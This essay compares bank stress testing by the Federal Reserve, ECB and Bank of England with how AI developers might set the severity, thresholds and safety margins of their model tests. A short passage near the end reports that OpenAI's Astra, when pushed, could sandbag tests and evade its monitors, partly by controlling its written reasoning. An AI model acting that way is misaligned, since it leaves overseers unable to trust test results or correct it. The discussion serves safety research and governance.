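The 2026 scenario begins when investors suddenly become unwilling to hold risky assets. Share prices collapse, with two-thirds of the fall occurring in the first three months. Households then spend less, companies cut jobs and investment, and property prices fall for two years. The table compares the scenario with the worst quarterly figures in the Federal Reserve's historical data for the 2007–2009 crisis and its aftermath.

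| | 2026 scenario | 2007–2009 crisis and aftermath |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | From 4.5% to 10% | From 4.4% to 9.9% |
| Output | Down 4.6% | Down about 4% |
| House prices | Down 30% in two years | Down 31% in five years |
| Commercial property prices | Down 39% | Down 39% |
| Share prices | Down 58% in nine months | Down 48% in 18 months |
| Extra yield on medium-grade corporate bonds over government bonds | 5.7 points | 6 points |
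| Expected share price volatility (VIX index) | 72 | 81 |

The scenario is close to a repeat of that crisis, except that share and house prices fall much faster and the bond and volatility figures are slightly milder. The Federal Reserve explicitly used the crisis as its benchmark for other countries. Output in the euro area, Britain and Japan ends up about 7.5 percent below its expected path, as it did in early 2009.

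The Federal Reserve had published a proposed version of the scenario in October 2025 and received five comments. One commenter called it overly severe and implausible, and argued that its variables would not move together in this way. The commenter also said that the largest fall in share prices the guide allows, 60 percent in nine months, would be more than twice as fast as any on record. That is an overstatement, because the published data show a fall of 38 percent in the nine months to March 2009, and a 60 percent fall would be about 1.6 times as large. But the commenter was right that a fall of this size and speed would be new. The Federal Reserve accepted this and replied that no two recessions have been identical and that scenarios should not be limited to past events.

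The final version, published in February 2026, increased the proposed fall in share prices from 54 to 58 percent and the proposed fall in house prices from 29 to 30 percent. Newer data caused both changes. Share prices had risen further, so the formula gave a larger fall, and houses had become slightly more expensive relative to income. Peak unemployment did not change. The Federal Reserve (2026) reduced two parts of a separate market shock for trading banks, the shocks to certain commodities and to mortgage bonds from government-backed agencies.

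When the Federal Reserve updates a scenario, it normally keeps the same peak or low point for variables without a strict formula. If unemployment had risen to 4.8 percent between the proposal and the final version, the rise in the scenario would have shrunk to 5.2 points. The peak would have stayed at 10 percent, so the worsening economy would not have made the test harsher at the last minute.

### Sudden losses at trading banks

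A recession unfolds over years, but a bank that trades bonds, currencies and derivatives can lose billions in days. The Federal Reserve therefore adds a global market shock for eight banks with large trading operations. It applies sudden price changes to the positions each bank held on one date, October 17, 2025 for the 2026 test. The losses count in the first quarter of the scenario and reduce the bank's capital from then on. The size of each price change depends on how quickly a bank could sell or hedge the asset in a crisis. The Federal Reserve uses price movements over one month for government bonds and shares, and over three months for assets that are harder to sell, such as mortgage securities without a government-backed guarantee.

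Ten banks, the same eight plus two that mainly hold securities for other investors, must also assume that their largest counterparty defaults. A counterparty is the other side of a trade, such as a hedge fund that owes the bank money on a derivative. Each bank identifies the counterparty whose default would cost it the most after the market shock has changed the value of their trades. It excludes certain governments, major clearing houses and some international institutions. This part of the test therefore depends on each bank's own exposures, whereas the recession is the same for every bank.

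Interest rates also move in opposite directions in the market shock and the recession. In the 2026 recession, the yield on 10-year government bonds falls by 1.8 percentage points. In the market shock, yields rise sharply because investors expect high inflation, as in the oil crisis of the 1970s. Using both tests whether a bank's trading book could survive a rise in rates that the recession leaves out, although the combination would be strange as a forecast.

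### Europe and Britain start from named risks

In the European Union, the scenario starts with a narrative about the risks that the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors dangers to the financial system as a whole, considers most serious. Working with the European Central Bank, the Board turns these risks into shocks such as higher energy prices or weaker foreign demand. Economic models then translate the shocks into paths for output, unemployment and property prices in each country. In the 2025 scenario, worsening geopolitical tensions and new trade barriers disrupted supply chains, and EU output fell by 6.3 percent over three years. The scenario also gave separate growth figures for different industries, so a bank that lent mainly to exporters could face larger losses than one that lent to hospitals.

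This approach can capture a danger that has never caused a recession, and it can treat countries differently. But a persuasive story doesn't determine how large the shocks should be. No simple formula like the American one sets the peak in unemployment, and the severity can drift unintentionally from one test to the next. That helps explain why Figueres and colleagues at the European Central Bank developed a way to measure each scenario's severity against past recessions.

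The American approach has the opposite weakness, because it could leave a bank prepared for the usual recession but not for the danger that is growing. The Federal Reserve used to add what it calls salient risks to its recession scenarios, such as an oil price shock or a sharp slowdown in China. One commenter in 2019 suggested also including a war with North Korea or a collapse of Bitcoin. The Federal Reserve now acknowledges that targeting an overall level of severity gives such risks less weight, but accepts this for the sake of predictability.

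The Bank of England adjusts the severity of its stress test for good and bad times and builds the scenario around current risks. Its policymakers make the test harsher as they see risks build up, relying more on their own judgment than on a formula. Since 2025 the Bank has run its main test of bank capital every two years instead of every year. In the 2025 scenario, supply disruptions push inflation to 10 percent and the Bank raises its interest rate to 8 percent. Unemployment reaches 8.5 percent and house prices fall by 28 percent. British borrowers therefore face higher interest payments as unemployment rises, whereas short-term rates fall almost to zero in the American recession scenario.

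### Several scenarios and reverse stress tests

Some banks lose more when interest rates rise, and others lose more when rates fall. Suppose bank A holds many long fixed-rate loans and would lose $9 billion if rates rose but $3 billion if they fell. Bank B earns most of its income from variable-rate loans and would lose $3 billion if rates rose but $9 billion if they fell. A single scenario with falling rates would make A look three times as safe as B. Averaging the losses from a rising-rate and a falling-rate scenario would give $6 billion for each bank and hide both weaknesses. Using the larger loss for each bank would show that each could lose $9 billion.

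Supervisors have begun to use this reasoning. In 2024, the Bank of England used its own models to test the banks against one scenario with rising interest rates and one with falling rates. Under the American rules finalized in September, trading banks will face two market shocks each year and the one with the larger loss will count, according to a Chinese news report (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). The new rules also average each bank's results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Averaging makes capital requirements steadier, but it doesn't reveal a weakness that neither year's scenario tested.

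Using several scenarios also makes it harder for banks to prepare for one particular recession while taking more risk elsewhere. But if the worst result always sets the requirement, adding a scenario can raise the measured loss but never lower it. With 50 scenarios, the strangest one might set every bank's requirement, so the supervisor still has to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to include. More scenarios also mean more work for banks and supervisors, which is one reason to keep a standard recession for setting capital requirements and explore other dangers separately.

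A reverse stress test starts from a bank's failure and looks for scenarios that would cause it, so no one has to guess the right scenario in advance. For example, a bank with $12 billion of capital that could not operate with less than $5 billion would fail if it lost more than $7 billion. In the supervisor's recession scenario, it loses $4 billion on its mortgages and passes. Its staff then look for ways it could lose more than $7 billion. Mortgage losses would be that large only if house prices fell by more than half, which seems remote. But the bank also owns $60 billion of long-term bonds, which lose about 6 percent of their value for each percentage point that interest rates rise. If rates rose by two points and the bank had to sell the bonds, it would lose $7.2 billion. This is far more plausible than the collapse in house prices, and a recession scenario with falling rates would not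 have revealed it. Silicon Valley Bank had a similar weakness when its depositors withdrew their money in 2023.

In December 2025 the European Central Bank announced a reverse stress test, in which the supervisor sets the amount of damage and each bank works out what could cause it. It asked 110 banks to identify the geopolitical events that would reduce their main capital ratio by at least 3 percentage points. The scenarios could differ completely from one bank to another, which makes the results hard to compare, and a bank may not think of the events most likely to make it fail. Reverse tests therefore work best alongside a scenario that is the same for every bank.

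### What could carry over to AI

AI developers cannot use the economics in the Federal Reserve's method, but they could copy its form. Before it has a model to release, a developer could publish a rule for choosing attackers, testing effort and safety margins. OpenAI instead chose the scenarios for Astra's safeguards when the model already existed. A developer with a written rule could still change its mind, but outsiders would see the change and could ask for a reason.

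The floor is the easiest part to adapt. Suppose a developer has its testers attack the safeguards for three times as long as the longest real attack it detected in the past year, but always for at least 600 hours. If the longest attack took 50 hours, three times that would be only 150 hours, so the testers would spend 600. If it took 400 hours, they would spend 1,200. The floor matters most in quiet years, because the developer may have failed to detect some attacks.

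American supervisors ease a bank's stress scenario in a slump because demanding more capital then could restrict lending and harm the wider economy. AI developers have less reason to ease their tests after a serious incident. Stricter tests might delay a useful product, but they would not normally make the next incident more likely. A rule for AI could therefore tighten the tests when conditions look calm and tighten them further after an incident.

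Past disasters can serve as reference points, as the 2007–2009 crisis does for banks. Anthropic already uses COVID-19 this way for novel weapons. For cyberattacks, a developer could start with NotPetya, malicious software that spread around the world in 2017 and caused about $10 billion in damage by a US government estimate, ten times California's harm threshold. Neither event involved a modern AI model, so the developer would still have to judge how much worse or more likely a model could make something similar. But if its scenario were milder than something that had already happened, it would have to explain why.

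The unemployment rate is the hardest part to replace, because no measure of AI risk has all of its properties. Government statisticians have measured unemployment for decades, it rises and falls, and bank losses tend to rise with it. Economists also have models that link it to output and interest rates.

One advantage of a score for general AI ability is that outside groups can measure it for every new model. But such scores keep rising, so they have the problem that led the Federal Reserve to reject the ratio of house prices to rents. Nobody knows what level is normal, and new models would soon pass a fixed floor. The scores also don't measure how many people want to misuse a model or whether its safeguards would stop them. Counts of past incidents reflect real misuse, but they depend on who detects and reports it, and they contain almost no catastrophes.

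The success rate of people attempting a dangerous task with a model's help is more closely related to the harm. However, developers use different tasks and participants, and the trials are too expensive to repeat every month. Even a reliable success rate for biological weapons would be of little use for judging the threat from cyberattacks or from an AI system that sabotages its developer. A recession causes losses on mortgages, company loans and shares together, which is why one variable can anchor the whole bank scenario. AI threats have less in common, so each probably needs its own anchor.

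For cyberattacks, one candidate measure is the dollar cost of breaking into a standard set of well-defended systems with the best available model. Testers could measure it repeatedly, and a falling cost would mean worse conditions. They would have to keep replacing the systems as defenders fixed the flaws, which would make comparisons over time less exact. Biological weapons have no equivalent measure, because nobody can safely carry out a whole attack to see what it costs.

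## How to measure severity and choose how far into the tail to test

A supervisor can measure the severity of a recession scenario by comparing it with past recessions, with forecasts, or with other equally plausible scenarios. Each comparison shows how far the scenario lies into the tail, the unlikely bad end of the range of outcomes. How far into the tail to test is a separate choice, which depends on the harm from preparing for too little and the waste from preparing for too much. AI developers have hardly any data for either task, so researchers have begun to build estimates from the individual steps of an attack.

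### Past recessions and forecasts

Figueres and colleagues scored scenarios against history by adapting a method that Durdu, Edge and Schwindt proposed in 2017 for the Federal Reserve's scenarios. A variable scores 0 if its worst value in the scenario equals the average worst value in mild recessions, and 100 if it equals the worst value in any recession. For example, if unemployment peaked at an average of 9 percent in mild recessions and at 13 percent in the worst recession, a scenario with a peak of 12 percent would score 75. They then average the scores of several variables, in one version giving more weight to those that do more damage to banks' capital.

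European scenarios became harsher on this scale over time, and those of 2023 and 2025 were the harshest. The score is easy to understand, but it depends on which countries and variables are included. It also does not measure probability. A score of 100 means that something this bad has happened before, and one such event in a century of records is consistent with a true rate of once in 50 years or once in 300.

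Forecasts can supply the missing probability. For one forward-looking measure, the researchers take the random shocks that a statistical model needs to reproduce the official forecast, and calculate how far those shocks must shift to produce the adverse scenario instead. They express the result like the bias of a coin, where 0.5 (a fair coin) means no shift and a value near 1 means a very large one. The 2020 scenario scored 0.81, the 2023 scenario about 0.93 and the 2025 scenario about 0.90. The researchers treat 0.8 as a sensible lower limit for a scenario that is severe but plausible. This limit helps to exclude mild scenarios but doesn't show when a harsh one has become implausible.

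By this measure the 2023 scenario was slightly harsher than the 2025 one. The order reverses when the researchers account for financial risk at the start of each scenario. Financial stress was high in 2022, so forecasts already allowed for deep recessions, which made the 2023 scenario's fall in output less extreme. The 2025 scenario began in calmer conditions and went further into the tail of its forecasts. The researchers also used a model in which high debt amplifies shocks. In the riskier conditions of 2023, the shocks behind the 2025 scenario would have cut output by 0.9 percentage points more than the official 2023 scenario did. For 2021 the gap is 3 points.

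Supervisors should measure a scenario's severity against history if they want banks to be ready for a recession of a fixed depth, and against forecasts if they want banks to be ready for one of a fixed probability. But forecasts can be misleading after a long calm, as banks' risk models were before 2008. A historical score doesn't depend on current conditions in this way, so it is a better basis for setting a minimum severity. Forecasts can then justify a more severe scenario when risks are high.

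### The worst loss at a given level of plausibility

These methods grade a scenario that someone has already chosen. Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues instead set a level of plausibility and searched for the scenario that would cost the bank most (*How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, 2009).

They measured plausibility by the Mahalanobis distance. This is how far a scenario lies from the average outcome, allowing for how much each variable usually moves and how closely the variables move together. Take two shocks, x and y, each measured in standard deviations (one standard deviation is roughly the size of a typical movement). Their correlation, r, is 1 if they always move together and −1 if they always move in opposite directions. The squared distance is:

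(x² − 2rxy + y²) / (1 − r²)

Let x be a rise in unemployment and y a fall in house prices, both measured in standard deviations, with a correlation r of 0.8. If x and y are both 3, the squared distance is (9 − 14.4 + 9) / 0.36 = 10, so the distance is 3.2. If house prices instead rise by 3, y is −3, the squared distance is (9 + 14.4 + 9) / 0.36 = 90, and the distance is 9.5. The second distance is larger, even though the shocks are the same size, because unemployment and house prices usually move in opposite directions.

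If the shocks follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, as *A factor-model approach for correlation scenarios and correlation stress-testing* (2018) explains. We can use this to convert distance into probability. The table gives the probabilities for four scenarios under a normal distribution and under a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, in which extreme shocks are more common.

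| Rise in unemployment | Fall in house prices | Distance | Chance of a scenario at least this distant, normal distribution | Same chance, more extreme shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 1 in 90 | 1 in 30 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.2 | 1 in 150 | 1 in 36 |
| 3 | 0 | 5.0 | 1 in 270,000 | 1 in 180 |
| 3 | −3 | 9.5 | 1 in 35 billion billion | 1 in 2,100 |

The order is the same in both columns, but the probabilities are very different. Distance is therefore more useful for judging which of two scenarios is more plausible than for estimating how likely either one is.

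In the third row, leaving house prices at their average while unemployment soars makes the scenario much less plausible than letting them fall. This is an easy mistake to make because the average can look like a moderate choice. Breuer and colleagues prove that a scenario is most plausible when the other variables take their expected values given the stressed ones. Here, house prices would fall by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4.

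The researchers tried their search on a bank that had lent the equivalent of €1 million to 100 borrowers, either in euros, their home currency, or in Swiss francs. The bank expected a profit of about €16,000. A 3 percent fall in output, at a distance of 5.4, cut the expected profit on the riskier franc loans by only about €50. Another scenario at the same distance turned the profit into a loss of about €98,000, more than the €80,000 of capital the rules required. The danger was the exchange rate, because a stronger franc increases what borrowers owe in euros and causes more of them to default. The search mattered much less for the riskier euro loans, where the expected profit was about €14,200 in the hand-picked recession and €13,300 in the worst case.

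Testing one variable at a time would have missed part of the risk. In the worst scenario within a distance of 4, the separate effects of the exchange rate, interest rate and output explained only about 66 percent of the loss on the riskier franc loans, and the rest came from the three changing together.

Earlier researchers had defined the search area by probability instead of distance, for example as the region that contains 95 percent of outcomes. The result then depends on how many variables the bank uses, a problem that a fixed distance avoids. Breuer and colleagues give the example of two risk managers with the same bonds. One describes interest rates with 150 variables and the other with 310, so the second would calculate a maximum loss 1.4 times as large.

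The same idea can improve a reverse stress test. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) describes a search for the most plausible scenario that would breach a bank's capital limit. *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that the conditions behind extreme losses tend to cluster around the most likely combinations, so a few scenarios can represent many possible disasters.

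AI developers cannot calculate such distances because nobody has measured how attackers' skill, money and patience vary together. But they can check whether a scenario's assumptions fit together. For example, a model that could guide an expert virologist but couldn't write a simple program would resemble the bottom row of the table, since abilities tend to rise together. Developers can also list several attacks that seem about equally plausible and test the one that would do the most harm, even if another is easier to test.

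### A rule for choosing the percentile

Operations researchers have a simple rule for deciding how much to prepare, known as the newsvendor rule after the problem of how many papers a seller should stock. Suppose each unit of harm beyond what someone prepared for costs U, and each unit of unnecessary preparation costs O. One more unit of preparation saves U if the outcome is worse than the current level and wastes O if it isn't. Let F be the probability that the outcome is no worse than the current level. The expected saving is then U × (1 − F), and the expected waste is O × F. More preparation is worthwhile until the two are equal, which happens when:

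F = U / (U + O)

If under-preparing and over-preparing are equally bad, the best level to prepare for is the median outcome. If under-preparing is 9 times as bad, the best level is the 90th percentile, and if it is 99 times as bad, it is the 99th.

A bank might have a 90 percent chance of losing less than $5 billion in the next recession, a 99 percent chance of losing less than $9 billion and a 99.9 percent chance of losing less than $14 billion. It should then prepare to lose $5 billion if the cost ratio is 9 to 1, $9 billion if it is 99 to 1 and $14 billion if it is 999 to 1. A large disagreement about the costs has a modest effect because the bank's losses grow slowly toward the tail. The same disagreement would matter far more for pandemics or cyberattacks, where the 99th percentile might be ten times as bad as the 90th.

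The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer what costs would justify a supervisor's choice of severity. Most of the European scenarios that Dallari and Gattini studied lay below the 10th percentile of forecast growth. That severity would be right if a shortfall in preparation cost at least nine times as much as an excess. Someone who thinks those tests are too harsh can then say which of the two costs they would estimate differently.

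### What severe tests cost

For banks, the main cost of a severe test is lost lending. *Lending Implications of U.S. Bank Stress Tests* (Acharya, Berger and Roman, 2018) found that tested banks reduced lending, particularly to riskier borrowers. *Stress Tests and Small Business Lending* (Cortés and colleagues, 2020) found that the banks most affected by the tests lent less to small firms and charged them more. But total lending to small firms did not fall, because smaller banks took up some of the business. Some of the lost loans were also ones a prudent bank should have refused, so the fall in tested banks' lending overstates the cost to the economy.

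Severe scenarios lead AI developers to adopt expensive safeguards. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its expanded monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the model use it monitored, although the figure varied greatly between tasks. It also paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. These costs show that a developer can estimate O fairly well. They don't show that the scenarios were too severe, because they followed a real break-in and early evidence about Astra.

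An estimate of O lets a developer calculate what a safeguard must achieve. If a developer spends $100 million a year on running the models it monitors, a 20 percent overhead costs $20 million. The monitoring pays for itself if it cuts the yearly probability of an accident that would cause $10 billion of damage by 0.2 percentage points. It is much harder to establish whether monitoring achieves that reduction than to establish what it costs.

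Stricter safeguards can also block more legitimate work. On cybersecurity, OpenAI argues that no system can guarantee that it will prevent all misuse without severely affecting defensive uses. Attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing, such as help finding a flaw in a program. Suppose a model receives a million requests, 100 of them malicious. A filter that catches 90 percent of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the others stops 90 malicious requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones. A stricter filter that catches 99 percent and wrongly blocks 5 percent stops 9 more malicious requests and about 40,000 more legitimate ones.

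That could be worthwhile for requests about making a pathogen, since few people need to ask for such help. In cybersecurity it might increase the danger, because some of the blocked defenders would have fixed flaws that attackers later use. An overly severe test can therefore reduce safety as well as profit. It can also lose influence inside a company. Breuer and colleagues point out that managers who receive an alarming result from a very implausible scenario have to decide whether to react at all. If they learn to dismiss such results, they may also dismiss an alarming result from a more plausible scenario.

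### Losses that are unlimited or irreversible

The newsvendor rule works even with a very long tail, as long as each extra unit of harm is equally bad. It fails when U has no limit. As U grows, U / (U + O) approaches 1, and following the rule means preparing for the worst outcome anyone can imagine. Even a U-to-O ratio of a million to one leads to the 99.9999th percentile, which nobody can estimate for AI.

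The rule also minimizes the average cost over many repetitions, which is a poor aim if one failure could be final. A developer that prepares for the 99th percentile every year has about a 40 percent chance of at least one worse year in the next 50, if the years are independent. Bank supervisors can learn from such a year and rebuild, but a year that killed most of humanity might leave no chance to recover. To keep the chance of any year being worse than it prepared for down to 1 percent over 50 years, the developer would have to prepare for about the 99.98th percentile every year.

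*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, argues that AI developers have not faced this problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, published the essay, which represents only its authors' views. They examined versions of the Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI frameworks dated between December 2023 and March 2025.

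Collman and colleagues argue that a developer should estimate the total risk and stop when it exceeds the expected benefits, because the worst outcome of AI development is extinction, whereas a failed bridge or a car crash does limited harm. The five frameworks instead listed foreseeable dangers and described tests for them, which implied that any danger missing from the list was small enough to ignore. Anthropic, for example, left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that a poorly understood danger should be included with a wider range of estimates.

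They also criticize how developers interpret tests. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but failing to find the ability doesn't show that it is absent. Testers may have missed it, the model may have hidden it, or someone may later find a better way to use the model. None of the frameworks adequately allowed for these possibilities. Gaps are especially serious when an adversary is looking for them, because covering 99 percent of the possible routes might stop only 1 percent of attacks if attackers switch to the routes that remain.

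Collman and colleagues want developers to publish estimates of total risk, the reliability of their safeguards, the error rates of their tests and the residual risk they would accept. They argue that a rough guess would be enough for dangers nobody has thought of, since a 20 percent chance of disaster has very different implications from a 2 percent or 0.2 percent chance. They expect outsiders to dispute the numbers and consider that a large part of the reason to publish them.

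Such numbers could mislead, because a company under commercial pressure could choose a low figure and a regulator might give it more weight than it deserves. This concern justifies publishing ranges and the reasoning behind them more than it justifies publishing nothing, since a decision to release a model already depends on someone's judgment that the risk is low enough.

A better reply is that a high estimate doesn't prove that any one company should stop, because the total risk might not fall if one careful developer paused. The risk to society depends on every developer, as the companies themselves stress. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic calling safety "a collective action problem" and Google DeepMind writing that its measures will protect society only if others provide similar protection.

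But this reply makes estimates more necessary. Staying in the race makes the world safer if the yearly risk of catastrophe is 2 percent with the careful developer in it and 2.5 percent without, and more dangerous if the figures are reversed. A developer that uses this argument needs at least a rough idea of both figures.

The essay is therefore more convincing about disclosure than about halting. It mostly asserts, rather than argues, that artificial superintelligence would most likely lead to disaster, and it says that readers need not share this belief to see the frameworks' weaknesses. OpenAI has since dealt with one of those weaknesses in practice, by tightening its controls on Astra when tests could not rule out a critical ability. The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined later in 2025 still lacked numbers.

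### Estimates built from the steps of an attack

There is little real-world experience with catastrophic AI risk, so the evidence comes mainly from capability tests and expert judgment, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). One way to use this evidence is to divide an attack into parts that experts can estimate separately. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how. The researchers work at SaferAI, the nonprofit that produced the comparison of 12 frameworks.

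They first choose a set of scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and method. They then estimate the harm without AI from the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. Next they choose an indicator of AI ability, such as a benchmark score, and ask experts how each estimate would change if a model reached a given score. Finally, a computer draws thousands of values from the experts' ranges and combines them into a range for the total harm.

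An invented case shows how the parts combine. Without AI, 20 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year, 5 percent succeed and each success costs $2 million, so the expected harm is $20 million. With AI there are 25 groups, 12 attempts each, a success rate of 8 percent and a cost of $2.5 million, so the expected harm is $60 million. None of the changes looks dramatic, but together they triple the harm. Errors also multiply, so if all four estimates are twice as high as they should be, the total is 16 times too high.

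In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They divided each attack into steps, such as getting into a network and then spreading through it, and multiplied together each step's probability of success, given that the previous step had worked. The indicators were the hardest tasks a model could complete on two cybersecurity benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.

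The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, a ransomware attack on small and medium-sized firms. Each expert gave a best guess, a highest and lowest plausible value and a level of confidence, then discussed the differences with the others and estimated again. This scenario required 50 sets of estimates from each expert, so for the other scenarios the researchers used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

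With the best AI of late 2025, the estimated harm was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose again, as expected, for a hypothetical model that could complete all the benchmark tasks the researchers used. AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. No single factor explained most of the increase in harm. In some scenarios AI mainly brought in more attackers, and in others it mainly made attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging. A framework that tests only whether a model makes an attack more likely to succeed would miss increases in the number of attackers and the damage they do.

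The estimated harm fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. According to the simulated experts, AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But at least part of the fall came from the method, because the simulated experts' ranges were narrower than those in the original data. The narrower ranges left out some very costly outcomes, which lowered the average.

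In the ransomware scenario for smaller firms, where the human and simulated experts could be compared directly, their probability estimates differed by only 6 percent on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70 percent lower, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The human estimates also had a longer tail, which grew as the hypothetical model became more capable. Simulated estimates may therefore be least reliable for the extreme outcomes that a severe scenario should cover.

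Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions. They left out new defenses and assumed that attackers could get past the models' safeguards. Their method also doesn't cover entirely new kinds of attack, and experts find it hard to judge rare, enormous losses by intuition. The AI they called state of the art is now out of date, and given what Astra can do, their hypothetical model is probably closer to today's AI.

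Scenarios with the same expected harm can also differ greatly in severity. An expected harm of $60 million could come from 24 thefts a year of $2.5 million each, or from a one in 1,000 chance of a $60 billion attack on a power grid. Only the grid attack could exceed California's threshold for a single incident. To choose a percentile, a developer needs the probability that harm exceeds a given amount. Murray and colleagues suggest decision-makers may prefer this measure.

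Anterola and colleagues tried to turn such estimates into minimum thresholds that every developer could share. They could make the calculation for cyberattacks, though they had to assume many of the inputs. They started from a global cost of cybercrime of about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion. If AI raised cybercrime by 1 percent, the added harm would be $5 billion using the global estimate and $166 million using the FBI figure. These are five times and about a sixth of the $1 billion in California's law, although the law counts damage from one incident and these are yearly totals. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to defend any number.

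### From a risk tolerance to a test result

Most developers start with a capability and then ask whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under the criteria that Stelling and colleagues used to grade frameworks, a developer instead states its risk tolerance first. It then sets a threshold for an indicator of danger, such as a test score, and a matching standard for its safeguards, so that the remaining risk stays within the tolerance. US aviation regulators already state a tolerance for the most serious failures, which Murray, Barrett and colleagues cite as less than one in a billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flight.

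Suppose a developer will accept an added risk of one in 10,000 a year that its model enables an attack that kills at least 1,000 people. It expects five groups a year to attempt such an attack. Tests and expert estimates suggest that full access to the model would raise each group's chance of success by 0.2 percentage points. Without safeguards, the added risk would be 5 × 0.2 percent, or 1 percent a year. That is 100 times the tolerance, so the safeguards can let at most one group in 100 get the model's help. If the next model raised each group's chance by 1 percentage point, the safeguards could let at most one group in 500 get its help.

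By the same calculation, a model needs no safeguards against this danger if its uplift is no more than 0.002 percentage points, or one extra success in 50,000 attempts. No trial could detect such a small effect directly. The developer would have to test an easier step of the attack and use expert judgment to link the result to the final outcome, so the threshold would depend on that judgment. But outsiders could see the assumptions, and someone who expected 50 groups instead of five could work out that the safeguards should be ten times as reliable.

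Setting a tolerance for each danger separately can allow too much total risk. If a developer accepts a yearly risk of one in 1,000 for each of ten independent dangers, it accepts a yearly risk of almost one in 100 that at least one of them occurs. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes overall risk acceptance as underdeveloped for frontier AI, where the harms range from economic damage and deaths to the erosion of trust. A developer could avoid adding such different harms together by limiting the probability of at least one catastrophe and dividing that limit among the dangers. Accepting more risk from cyberattacks would then require accepting less from other dangers, such as biological weapons.

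## How much margin to leave between a test result and a threshold

A developer that has set a threshold still has to decide how close to it a model may come. The safety margin has to be wide enough to cover two problems. Tests often show less than a model can do, and the model or its successor will probably improve before the next test. At the pace of progress that METR measured in late 2026, a developer might need to raise the alarm when a model reaches an eighth of the ability that the developer considers dangerous.

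### What the margin has to cover

METR's time horizons, which measure AI ability, show how noisy test results can be. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The test contained few very long tasks, so a handful of successes or failures could change the estimate a lot. With the tasks it had in mid-2026, METR called any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

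The human times are uncertain too. METR (2026) had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for this. If the human times were wrong by as much as individual people differ in speed, the time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also leaves failed human attempts out of its averages, and counting them raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single score.

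Weak elicitation biases test results downward. METR tries out each model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses the software that suits it and fixes failures that have nothing to do with ability. It then runs each real task six times. A developer that skipped the preparation and allowed one attempt would see less of what the model can do, whereas an attacker can keep trying. A model with a 10 percent chance of completing a step has a 65 percent chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. More attempts would mainly help on tasks where a model's results are mixed, though. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

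Even thorough testers cannot use tools that nobody has built yet. After a release, outsiders connect the model to other software and learn how to get more out of it. One of the researchers on a biology trial warns that this could take months, in a personal essay on the trial's lessons published by METR (2026). Meanwhile the developer keeps training, so a reassuring result from January may not apply to the model it has in June.

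A model may also deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sandbag without detection. Astra was also better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which the monitors read for signs of trouble. These results are evidence only of what Astra can do when told to. But no multiplier can correct for sandbagging, because a model that hides its abilities could produce almost any low score. A developer needs other evidence, such as whether a score falls well short of what the model's size and training would predict.

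### Google's alert thresholds

Google uses alert thresholds mainly to allow for progress between tests. It designs each one to flag that a model may reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment. It calls the distance between the alert threshold and the critical capability level a safety buffer. If progress speeds up and the buffer becomes too small, Google may test more often or adjust the alert threshold.

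When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. Most plans center on safeguards, but if Google judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. This is sensible if the test turned out to be too easy, but it also allows a company to change a threshold after its model has reached it. Google's framework gives no figure for any alert threshold or buffer, so outsiders cannot tell from it when one has changed.

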